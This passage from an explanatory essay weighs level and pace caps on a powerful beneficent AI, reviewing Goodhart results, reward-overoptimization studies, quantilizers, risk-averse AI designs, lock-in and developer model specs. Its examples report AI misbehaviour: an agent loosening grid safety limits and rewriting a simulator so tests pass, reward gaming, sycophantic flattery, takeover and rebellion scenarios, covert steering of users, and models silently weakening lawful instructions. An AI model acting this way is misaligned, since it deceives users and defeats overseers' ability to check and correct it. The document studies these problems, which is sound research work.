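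The optimizer's curse is therefore weak support for a level cap. Suppose the AI estimates that it can raise welfare from 50 to 500, and half of that estimated gain is error. Welfare would then rise to 275. People who expected 500 would be very disappointed, but they would still be almost four times as well off as under a cap at 70.

### When a few errors are enormous

Wealth is *heavy-tailed*, which means extreme values are rare but much more common than on a normal curve. If two strangers have an enormous combined fortune, probably only one of them is a billionaire, whereas two strangers with an enormous combined height are probably both tall.

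An AI's estimate of a plan's value is the true value plus an error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and the true values are not, extremely high estimates come almost entirely from error. In that case, as the AI raises the minimum estimate it requires, the plans it accepts become no better on average than plans picked at random.

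The table illustrates this by adding a rare kind of error to the previous example. In the last column, one plan in a thousand has ordinary value but an error so large that the plan outranks all the sound ones.

| Plans compared | True value of the choice, normal errors only | True value with rare enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | about 0 |

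An AI that compared only 100 plans would do much better here than one that compared 10,000, which supports limiting how hard the AI searches. The result is called "catastrophic Goodhart," after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name makes the result sound worse than it is, because people end up about where they would have been without any optimization, unless the plans with enormous errors also happen to be harmful.

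Kwa and colleagues studied a common way of training chatbots. Developers first train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty may not help. The chatbot could behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally give an answer with an absurdly high score. This would make its average score huge while barely changing its average behaviour, but its answers would be no more useful. A rule requiring a benefactor to stay close to normal behaviour on average could fail in the same way.

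Kwa and colleagues prove that stronger optimization keeps increasing true value if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, and true value has no upper limit. But they doubt that real errors are unrelated to value. If an AI judges very good and very bad plans accurately but makes large errors about mediocre ones, an extreme search ends with a mediocre plan, even if the errors are light-tailed.

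They also examined two openly available reward models, scoring 30,000 random strings of text in one test and 16,000 chatbot answers in another. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a deliberate search for text with extreme scores found nothing that a chatbot could easily exploit. This is mildly reassuring about small reward models, but it is little evidence about an AI that plans for a whole society, whose every action could be affected by a single mistaken belief about what people value.

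### When the target leaves something out

Omitting a good from the target causes a different problem, because the AI can get more of what it measures by diverting resources from the omitted good. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of people's time and resources between comfort, which it measures, and friendship, which its designers forgot. Let the value of a life be the square root of comfort × friendship, so that people need both.

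People start with 20 units of comfort and 80 of friendship, a combination worth 40. As the AI adds comfort, its own measure keeps improving. The value of the combination rises to 50 when the two are equal, then falls back to 40 when comfort reaches 80 and to about 10 when comfort reaches 99.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a general version of this problem, with a fixed limit on what is possible, so that past some point more of one good means less of another. They prove that optimizing an incomplete target indefinitely can push people's welfare below any given level. This requires that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted good can fall very low. Diminishing returns often make the first condition true.

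The model leaves out growth. An AI that doubled the available resources could provide more comfort for a while without taking anything from friendship. But this only postpones the problem, since an AI that maximizes comfort has a use for whatever resources are left.

This supports a level cap much better than the optimizer's curse does. In the example, a cap on comfort at 50 would be ideal, and the theorem doesn't apply to an AI whose target gives it no reason to go beyond that point. But designers who don't know what they left out can't tell where to put the cap. If they set it at 90, the AI would stop short of what it could do and still leave people with a value of 30, less than they started with.

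Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that a pace cap can do better if people keep changing the target. At regular intervals, people give the AI a new target made up of the goods that matter most to them in the current state of the world. If the AI wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to respond, every step is an improvement until those goods matter no more than the ones left out. If the AI can also leave everything outside its current target untouched, people eventually reach the best possible state, and the cap only delays it.

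Without the assumption that the AI wastes nothing, it might destroy a lot of friendship for a trace of comfort, and the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off at once. People must also know what matters most to them at each stage, and the AI must not stop them from changing its target.

### How much designers would have to explain

Designers might hope to avoid omissions by describing human values in enough detail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much detail a very capable AI's target would need if people had to fix it in advance. In one example, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its target is based on the number of outages and the results of simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down, so the AI loosens the safety limits. It also changes the simulator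 so that its code keeps passing the tests. These changes, which a less competent AI could not have managed, make the outage count and test results look good while making a catastrophic blackout more likely.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe target must contain a minimum amount of information about people's values. The minimum is higher when safe outcomes are rarer. It is also higher when the AI can't count on reaching any particular outcome, because the target must then cover many alternatives.

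The minimum depends heavily on these quantities. In an invented example, the best outcome scores 1, pursuing an arbitrary goal would score about 0.01, anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, and even a very capable AI could bring about any given outcome only one time in a million. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits. Each judgment about which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons. A large company could arrange that, but Marklund and colleagues think a realistic target for a coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes, which nobody could supply.

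Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But people who know that a famine is bad for one village know a lot about what it would do to the next. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes that share the same value, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. The theorem is a serious warning about a target that designers write once and never revise, but a much weaker one about an AI that keeps learning what people want.

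They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a target may contain, some target of that size, optimized with some limited strength, does better than an AI with no information about people's wishes. This is encouraging for defenders of caps, but it doesn't give designers a way to find the right target or limit.

### Rise and fall in experiments

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how optimization affects true value. Human judgements were expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized chatbots against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, in which the chatbot writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one.

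The large model's score, which counted as the true value, rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it closely followed the curve

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *R* is the gain in true value and *d* measures how far the answers have moved from the chatbot's original behaviour. (Technically, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

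On this curve, true value peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. A chatbot that stops halfway to the peak still keeps 75 percent of the greatest possible gain. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses little, whereas the loss from going too far can grow without limit on this curve. Designers who knew roughly where the peak was would have a good reason to set a cap below it.

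But the peak can move. Larger proxies and more data produced better true scores, so an AI that came to understand people better as it grew more powerful might never reach the point where more optimization lowers the true score. People who claim that stronger optimization brings worse errors usually assume that the target stays equally flawed while the rest of the AI improves.

Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements, and the results fit well with the kind of curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

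In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how far more data can raise the peak. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as a stand-in for people, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested it on 128 new questions, with 8,192 answers to each.

The greatest true gain grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about its fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. The pattern also held when they made about a third of the labels wrong, though for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

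If the same were true of a benefactor, people could safely let it optimize harder as they gave it more feedback, but only a little harder each time. But the theory assumes that people choose what to compare without knowing which comparisons will be useful. An AI that asked well-chosen questions might learn faster. Both Gao's and Aouad's teams also used one AI model to judge another, so they couldn't detect mistakes that the judge shared with the proxy.

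### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and training on human approval had made the model far too agreeable. It praised poor ideas, and it could also reinforce users' doubts, feed their anger or encourage them to act rashly. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because of this excessive agreeableness.

OpenAI later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its standard tests and trials with a small share of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

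A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at that moment, not whether it was good for them. The case therefore resembles the example of comfort and friendship. It is weaker evidence about the role of optimization strength, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The harm also required no extraordinary power, since an AI limited to ordinary human abilities could have flattered users too.

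### Choosing among ordinary actions

Some researchers have tried to build restraint into how an AI chooses. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents Jessica Taylor's design for a *quantilizer*. Taylor was worried about cases like an AI that tries to make money on the stock market even if that causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts with a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and the probability of each. It ranks them by estimated value and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour leads to ruin one time in a million, a quantilizer that uses the top 1 percent leads to ruin at most one time in 10,000.

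Quantilizing works well against rare, enormous errors. In the earlier example, a quantilizer that uses the top 1 percent gets an average true value of about 1.7, while an AI that picks the best-looking of 10,000 plans gets almost nothing. But if all the errors are normally distributed, the quantilizer gets 1.9 and an AI that picks the best-looking of a million plans gets 3.4.

A powerful benefactor would lose far more than this, because the rule that limits harm also limits help. If ordinary people would come up with a plan that ends ageing one time in a trillion, the quantilizer chooses that plan at most one time in ten billion. It would be a very good doctor by today's standards but would almost never do anything that no doctor has done, so in practice the rule is close to a level cap.

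The guarantee also covers only one choice at a time. If an AI makes ten choices in a row, each from the better half of ordinary actions, a particular harmful sequence could become 1,024 times as likely. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter.

### Aiming for an acceptable range

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) have an AI aim for a range of acceptable results. Their simplest example is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. The instruction doesn't reward the AI for buying more fruit or driving the price down to zero.

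Before each action, the AI works out which results it could still reach. It then chooses an action, at random if necessary, and sets a new acceptable range for whatever situation follows, so that the expected totals stay within the original range. There are usually many ways to do this, so the AI can pick the most cautious one. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* argues for such agents and says that safety researchers should put much more effort into AIs that don't maximize any objective.

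This approach is attractive for a benefactor because an AI that could take people to 500 has many more ways of taking them to 70, and it can choose a gentle one. But people miss out on everything above the range, so a low range has the full opportunity cost of a level cap. Designers could reduce this loss by setting the range higher, but the AI would then have less freedom to be careful.

The guarantee covers only the expected result, so it allows a gamble with a 14 percent chance of 500 and an 86 percent chance of 0, which has an expected welfare of exactly 70. Designers would need a separate safety rule to prevent this. Dima and colleagues suggest several such rules, but they call them heuristics. They also assume that the AI has a complete model of a finite world in which it can never return to an earlier situation. These are strong assumptions for an AI that looks after eight billion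 people.

### Making the AI less ambitious

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), MacAskill and Thornley propose making AIs cautious about their own wealth and power. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over a 50 percent chance of $100. If it turned out to have bad goals, people could pay it to cooperate, because it would prefer a likely small reward to a slightly less likely takeover of the world.

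Their main example uses the curve *u* = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. It has the same form as the earlier bounded curve for human welfare, but it limits only what the AI gains. Suppose the AI gives a rebellion a 50 percent chance of success and thinks people are 51 percent likely to pay what they promise. An offer of $394, or about ten cents a day if paid as a wage, is then enough to keep it from rebelling.

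This design could sacrifice much less benefit than a quantilizer or a low aspiration. Investment funds pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to take sensible risks with other people's money, and people could similarly pay a cautious AI to pursue bold medical research. But humans should keep control of the research money. On the example curve, an AI that paid for good works out of its own wealth would value $1,000 almost as highly as $1 billion, so it would rarely give up a guaranteed small clinic for a chance at a cure.

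The method also fails if the AI is almost sure that a rebellion would succeed, which may be true of the kind of AI that could take people to 500. MacAskill and Thornley hope to use it on earlier, weaker systems that could help make later ones safe. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of them said they were unsure whether anyone could make a superintelligent AI reliably risk-averse.

### Errors that a cap leaves in place

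A cap on results may not limit the means an AI uses. Suppose an AI has to bring everyone to 70 and maximizes its chance of succeeding. Building clinics might work 99 percent of the time, while taking control of the food supply, the hospitals and the police might work 99.99 percent. The cap gives the AI no reason to prefer the clinics. To prevent such a takeover, designers would have to restrict how unusual the AI's actions may be, as in a quantilizer, or how much it gains from power.

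A cap cannot correct a target that is wrong from the start. If designers measure welfare by how content people say they are, the AI might find that it can raise the average answer to 70 by putting a mild sedative in the water. This would take no extreme search or superhuman plan. If people's real welfare fell from 50 to 40 and stayed there for 1,000 years, they would lose 10,000 units, about as much as they would lose by waiting under the original pace cap.

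The cap would still do some good here, because an AI that pushed the same measure to 500 might have to rebuild people's brains until they could feel nothing but contentment, which would be far worse and much harder to undo. But slower steps would not reveal the mistake, because people on the sedative would keep reporting that they were content. Somebody would need a way to judge their lives that didn't depend on the AI's measure.

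## Whether steps can be undone and caps lifted

Gradual improvement is safer than a leap only if people can undo a bad step and learn from it. Similarly, a temporary cap sacrifices less of the AI's benefit than a permanent one only if somebody eventually lifts it. Neither condition is certain to hold, and a powerful AI could make both less likely.

### Finding out before deciding

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. If people expect to learn more about what the area is worth, they have a reason to wait, even if they don't mind taking risks, because they can still develop it later but can't undo the development. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called *option value*.

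Suppose an AI offers an irreversible leap with a 60 percent chance of being worth +100 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −100. Its expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so people who have to decide today should accept. Now suppose they could first run a trial that would reveal the outcome but reduce the total value by 10. They would then leap only if the trial predicted a good outcome, and the expected value would be 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. If the trial revealed nothing, they would still leap, but the expected value would be only 20 − 10 = 10.

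Real trials fall somewhere in between. They can mislead people, and they can be hard to stop.

| What people do | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Leap at once | 20 |
| Run a trial that is always right | 50 |
| Run a trial that is right 80 percent of the time | 30 |
| Run a trial that is right 70 percent of the time | 20 |
| Run a trial that reveals nothing | 10 |
| Run a trial that is always right, but half the time commits people to the leap whatever it reveals | 30 |

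The benefit of a trial that is right 70 percent of the time barely outweighs the loss from running it. The result in the last row is surprisingly good, but only because the leap was already worth taking. If the chance of success were 40 percent instead of 60, people should not leap immediately, and a trial that was more likely than not to commit them would be worse than doing nothing.

Arrow and Fisher's wilderness will still be there next year, but some of the people waiting for an AI's help will die during the trial and never receive it. If half of those who stood to gain died before the trial ended, even a perfect trial would be worth only 20, no more than acting at once. Option value is therefore a much stronger reason for quick, informative trials than for simply waiting.

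### Small changes that are hard to take back

Some irreversible changes are plainly good, such as the eradication of smallpox. The disease killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccinators eliminated it country by country, with the last natural case in Somalia in 1977. A benefactor that refused to do anything irreversible would have left it alone. The value of being able to undo a change is the probability that people will want to undo it, multiplied by how much they would gain. That value was 0.4 × 100 = 40 for the leap in the example, but it is close to zero for eradicating smallpox.

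The vaccinators also had plenty of chances to learn before the last step, because they could see what worked in one country before moving on to the next. An AI might cure other diseases in the same way.

Other changes look harmless at first but become hard to reverse as they accumulate. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28 percent of patients. After it was introduced, they found one in only 22 percent of the patients they examined without it. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop. The doctors could probably regain the skill with practice.

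Suppose an AI becomes a better surgeon than any human, and hospitals stop training new ones. If a career lasts 35 years and the surgeons' ages are evenly spread, one in 35 of the original group retires each year. After ten years, 71 percent are still at work and could rebuild the profession by teaching new surgeons. After 35 years, none are left. No single year's step was irreversible, so a designer who checked only the latest step would never have seen a reason to stop. The designer would do better to measure how long it would take people to become able to manage without the AI, and to slow down or keep some surgeons in practice if that time kept growing.

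Changes in what people want are harder to undo, because someone whose preferences have shifted may not want to change them back. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Some of them consulted an AI adviser secretly instructed to promote a worse option. These advisers made the odds of preferring the worse option roughly five to eight times as high. Yet 76 to 87 percent of the people who consulted them called them helpful.

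The experiment looked at single decisions, so it provides little evidence that such changes last. It provides better evidence that people can learn nothing from a trial. If a benefactor tested each improvement by asking people whether they were pleased with it, most might approve of a change that had made them worse off.

Even without any secret aim, a benefactor could also weaken the judgement people need to decide whether to take the next step. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude for signs that it was undermining users' judgement about what to believe, value or do. Severe cases were rare, but the potential for them appeared to be growing.

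### Peaks that small steps cannot leave

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus pictures possible societies as a landscape where similar societies lie close together and better ones stand higher. If the landscape is rugged, people who only step upwards will stop at the first peak they reach, which may be a low one.

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight in September 1967. It could not have switched gradually, because having some vehicles on each side would have been far worse than having them all on either side. An AI limited to small changes that each improved things could not make a switch like this, and so could get stuck. If it brought everyone to a peak at 120 and every small step from there made things worse, its pace cap would unintentionally have become a level cap.

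Gaus also argues that people know much less about distant societies than about those close to their own. Suppose, for illustration, that how good one society is correlates at 0.9 with how good the next one is, and that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every further step. It falls to 0.35 after ten steps, and to about 0.01 after the 43 steps needed to climb from 70 to 500 in steps of 10. People at 70 could judge the next step fairly well, but they would know almost nothing about whether their route led to 500.

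Neither problem is a good argument for leaping. People who give up a clear improvement nearby for a distant ideal trade something they understand for something they can only guess at, which is the tyranny in Gaus's title. He puts more hope in an open society, where people with different outlooks explore different parts of the landscape.

A trial can also involve a large change but few people. Five thousand volunteers could try a way of life very unlike the present one. This would let people see what it is like without changing how everyone else lives, though it works only for ways of life that a small group can lead alone. Driving on the right, for example, could be tried on an island but not on a single street in Stockholm.

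Early steps can also determine where people end up, which economists call *path dependence*. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed how it can arise when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with each further user, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first person sensibly chooses A. So does the second, who gets 11 from A and would get 4 from B, and so does everyone after that. The thirtieth user gets 39, but would have got 91 if everyone had chosen B.

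Economists disagree about how common path dependence is. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly beat a better layout because typists had already learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for the better layout was poor. If path dependence is common, a far-sighted AI would be especially useful, because it could see where A and B were heading and help people switch together. A rule that let it consider only the next small step would waste that ability.

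### Lock-in by a benefactor and by a cap

*Lock-in* is a state in which people can no longer change their values or institutions in practice. In the past, death has usually prevented it, because founders die and their successors forget what they meant or stop caring. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. An institution run by AIs could store exact copies of the minds that understood its original aims, consult them whenever a dispute arose, and correct any errors. It might keep the same aims for millions of years.

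This is a strong argument for caution about an uncapped benefactor. If its designers had given it the moral views of 1800, it might have treated slaves kindly and prevented anyone from ever freeing them. We probably hold some views that are as bad, and we don't know which.

But a cap can lock in its designers' views just as firmly. If an AI enforces a level cap of 70 forever, it preserves one generation's opinion about how good life should be. The mechanism that keeps a benefactor's values from drifting would also keep its cap in place. Someone who worries about lock-in should therefore care less about whether the AI is capped than about whether people can later reverse that choice.

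A pace cap that allows only very slow change is safer in this respect, but it doesn't remove the danger. If the AI decides which direction people move in, it could still settle what to value through a series of small steps.

### How a temporary cap could last

Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could go wrong, and several apply to a temporary cap. For example, a pause introduced as a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, or people could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

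He suggests that this could happen through procrastination. Someone who has decided to swim may stand at the edge of the cold water and keep planning to go in a little later. Suppose that lifting a cap causes upheaval that does 10 units of harm this year and brings 15 units of benefit afterwards, and that people count anything beyond this year at half its value. Lifting it now looks like a net loss of 2.5 (−10 + 7.5), while lifting it next year looks like a net gain of 2.5 (−5 + 7.5). So they put it off, and next year they face the same figures.

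The cap could also last even if nobody is inconsistent in this way. The people in charge may never be very old or very ill, so each would personally do better to wait a few decades, and by then they will have been replaced by others in the same position. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body that can choose the date. A world with one beneficent AI might well have such an actor.

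If a cap expired unless people voted to renew it, inertia would tend to end the cap. But people might also fail to renew it while the AI was still dangerous. Designers could reduce that risk by making the cap expire in stages.

Stages would help with another problem on Bostrom's list. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, ending it could bring a sudden jump that is more dangerous than steady progress, and people will have had no practice living with the intermediate systems. A cap that holds everyone at 70 for 20 years and then allows 500 has the same problem, because the leap it was meant to make safer still happens all at once. Following the temporary cap with a pace cap would avoid this with a modest further loss.

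Bostrom compares pauses by who imposes them.

| Who pauses | What ends the pause | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, using up its lead | A competitor catches up | The lead may be too short to be much use |
| One government | The government changes its rules | Bureaucracy, a shift to military projects, a seizure of power |
| Many governments, by treaty | The parties agree to resume | A permanent ban, cheating, an enforcement regime that turns totalitarian |

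He finds the developer's pause relatively attractive because it is self-limiting and needs no new authority. But he says any lead is currently only a few months long. That would cover the shortest pauses that are optimal in his model, but not the ones that last a few years. A treaty could last long enough, but stricter enforcement would leave fewer places where anyone could show that the ban was no longer necessary.

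The same trade-off affects any cap on a benefactor. If only one company's AI is capped, people can use another, so they lose little from the cap and get little protection from it. If someone prevents uncapped AI from existing anywhere, the cap works, but whoever enforces this then has the kind of power the cap was supposed to keep from the AI. Anyone who defends a worldwide cap has to count this danger among its drawbacks.

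Bostrom's list covers only the dangers of pausing, so it doesn't show that pauses usually go wrong. He says even a failed call for a pause could do some good, for instance by bringing more money into safety research.

### Who may lift it

The designers could keep the power to lift the cap, give it to a government or a majority, or let each person lift their own. Suppose the AI holds everyone's welfare at 70 unless they ask for more, and six people in ten ask and reach 500. Average welfare is 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 70 = 328. This is well below 500, but the people at 70 could have had more and preferred not to. Under a cap that nobody can lift, the average is 70, and the people who would have asked for more have good reason to complain.

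Even if people could lift a cap by asking, they would lose a great deal if the AI only waited to be asked. Many people stick with the default. For example, far more workers save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically than when they have to sign up. People also can't ask for something they have never heard of. In 1700, nobody with an infected wound could have asked for antibiotics. The AI would therefore have to tell people what it could do.

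Once it does that, it can influence what they ask for. Given the experiment with the misaligned advisers, we can't assume that every request is a free choice. People could protect themselves by hearing from independent advisers, talking to volunteers who had already made the change, and waiting before doing anything permanent. They could also try a change for a month with the right to go back. We already expect similar safeguards before major surgery.

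If an improvement one person requests would endanger others, for instance because it involves a machine that could make a new virus, the others should have a say. The same goes for changes that nobody can make alone, such as altering the climate. Requiring everyone to agree would let one person block a change that everyone else wants. A better rule might require a simple majority to start a trial that people can stop, and a much larger majority to make the result permanent.

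A limit that people cannot lift makes most sense where it protects third parties, or where the AI could otherwise easily talk people into lifting it. It makes much less sense as a limit on how good someone's own life may become.

### What developers tell their models

Today's AI systems cannot take anyone to 500, but their developers already have to decide how much a model should help when nobody has asked it to.

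Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, says that failing to help usually has a downside, even if it is sometimes justified, and that the risk of being too cautious is just as real as the risk of causing harm. It also says that Anthropic expects to let AIs do more on their own as trust in them grows, but that giving them high-stakes power that people cannot take back is a much bigger step. This is close to a temporary cap on autonomy, and it treats reversible steps differently from irreversible ones.

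OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what was good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. The Spec also favours reversible actions.

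OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version therefore warns against two opposite mistakes, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The first is to follow instructions only literally, which fails people where they most need the model's abilities. The second is for the model to decide for itself what people truly want, or which future would be best for society, and then act on its conclusion, which replaces their judgement with its own. The model should instead point out what they may have overlooked, help them reflect, and leave the decision to them.

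Most of OpenAI's rules for its AI are much like a cap that people can lift by asking, with an AI that tells them what they could ask for. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that users and developers can change most of the rules, and that the firm limits are there only to protect people. But OpenAI writes those limits, and users who dislike them can only complain. Mowshowitz regrets that users can now override the guidance on controlling side effects, which is no longer one of the firm limits.

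These documents describe what developers are aiming for. OpenAI admits, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, tested 15 models on 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as writing up payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. The test counted how often a model weakened or changed the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 43 percent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30 percent, compared with an average of 6 percent for the other 13 models. (AlShikh co-founded Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses.)

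Some of these changes may have been sensible, but a good lawyer who objected to a clause would tell the client. A user who never learns of a change can't reverse it, however small it is, so even a well-meant override removes the protection that small steps are supposed to give. When challenged about 65 of its overrides, Claude admitted in three-quarters of them that it had substituted its own judgement, but this helps only users who noticed something to challenge.

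Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, published in March 2026, argues that AI models should do more good without being asked. It compares them to a city planner who, while designing a housing development, warns about flooding though nobody asked about it. One such warning does a little good, but AIs may soon advise governments and run whole research organizations, and Forethought thinks the benefits could then be enormous.

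Forethought answers two main objections. The first is that companies might use supposedly prosocial behaviour to impose their own values. Forethought would therefore limit this behaviour to uncontroversial aims and have companies publish those aims. The second is that an AI that cared about good outcomes might seize power to achieve them. Forethought would therefore train the AI to have modest habits, such as flagging large risks, rather than a goal of improving the world, and would rank these habits below rules against deceiving people or resisting human control.

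These answers work well for the city planner, who only speaks up and leaves the decision to others, but much less well for the AI in the original example. One reader replied that no social aim is uncontroversial, which seems too strong for flood warnings but not for halting ageing. The improvements with the largest opportunity cost are often the ones people disagree about most. Under Forethought's limits, an AI could mention them but would need somebody's consent to carry them out.

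Forethought concedes that AIs that help without being asked would also make dangerous AIs harder to identify. If people caught a model sabotaging a research project, they might not know whether it was seeking power or trying to prevent a disaster. To reduce this problem, AI companies could leave such habits out of the models they use for their own research, where sabotage could do the most damage.

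Forethought also considers starting with models that only follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then adding the prosocial habits once the danger of misalignment has fallen. It is not convinced that the delay is worthwhile. It also notes that users may by then expect AI without such habits, and that companies may be reluctant to change their aims. A temporary limit could then become permanent simply because people had got used to it.
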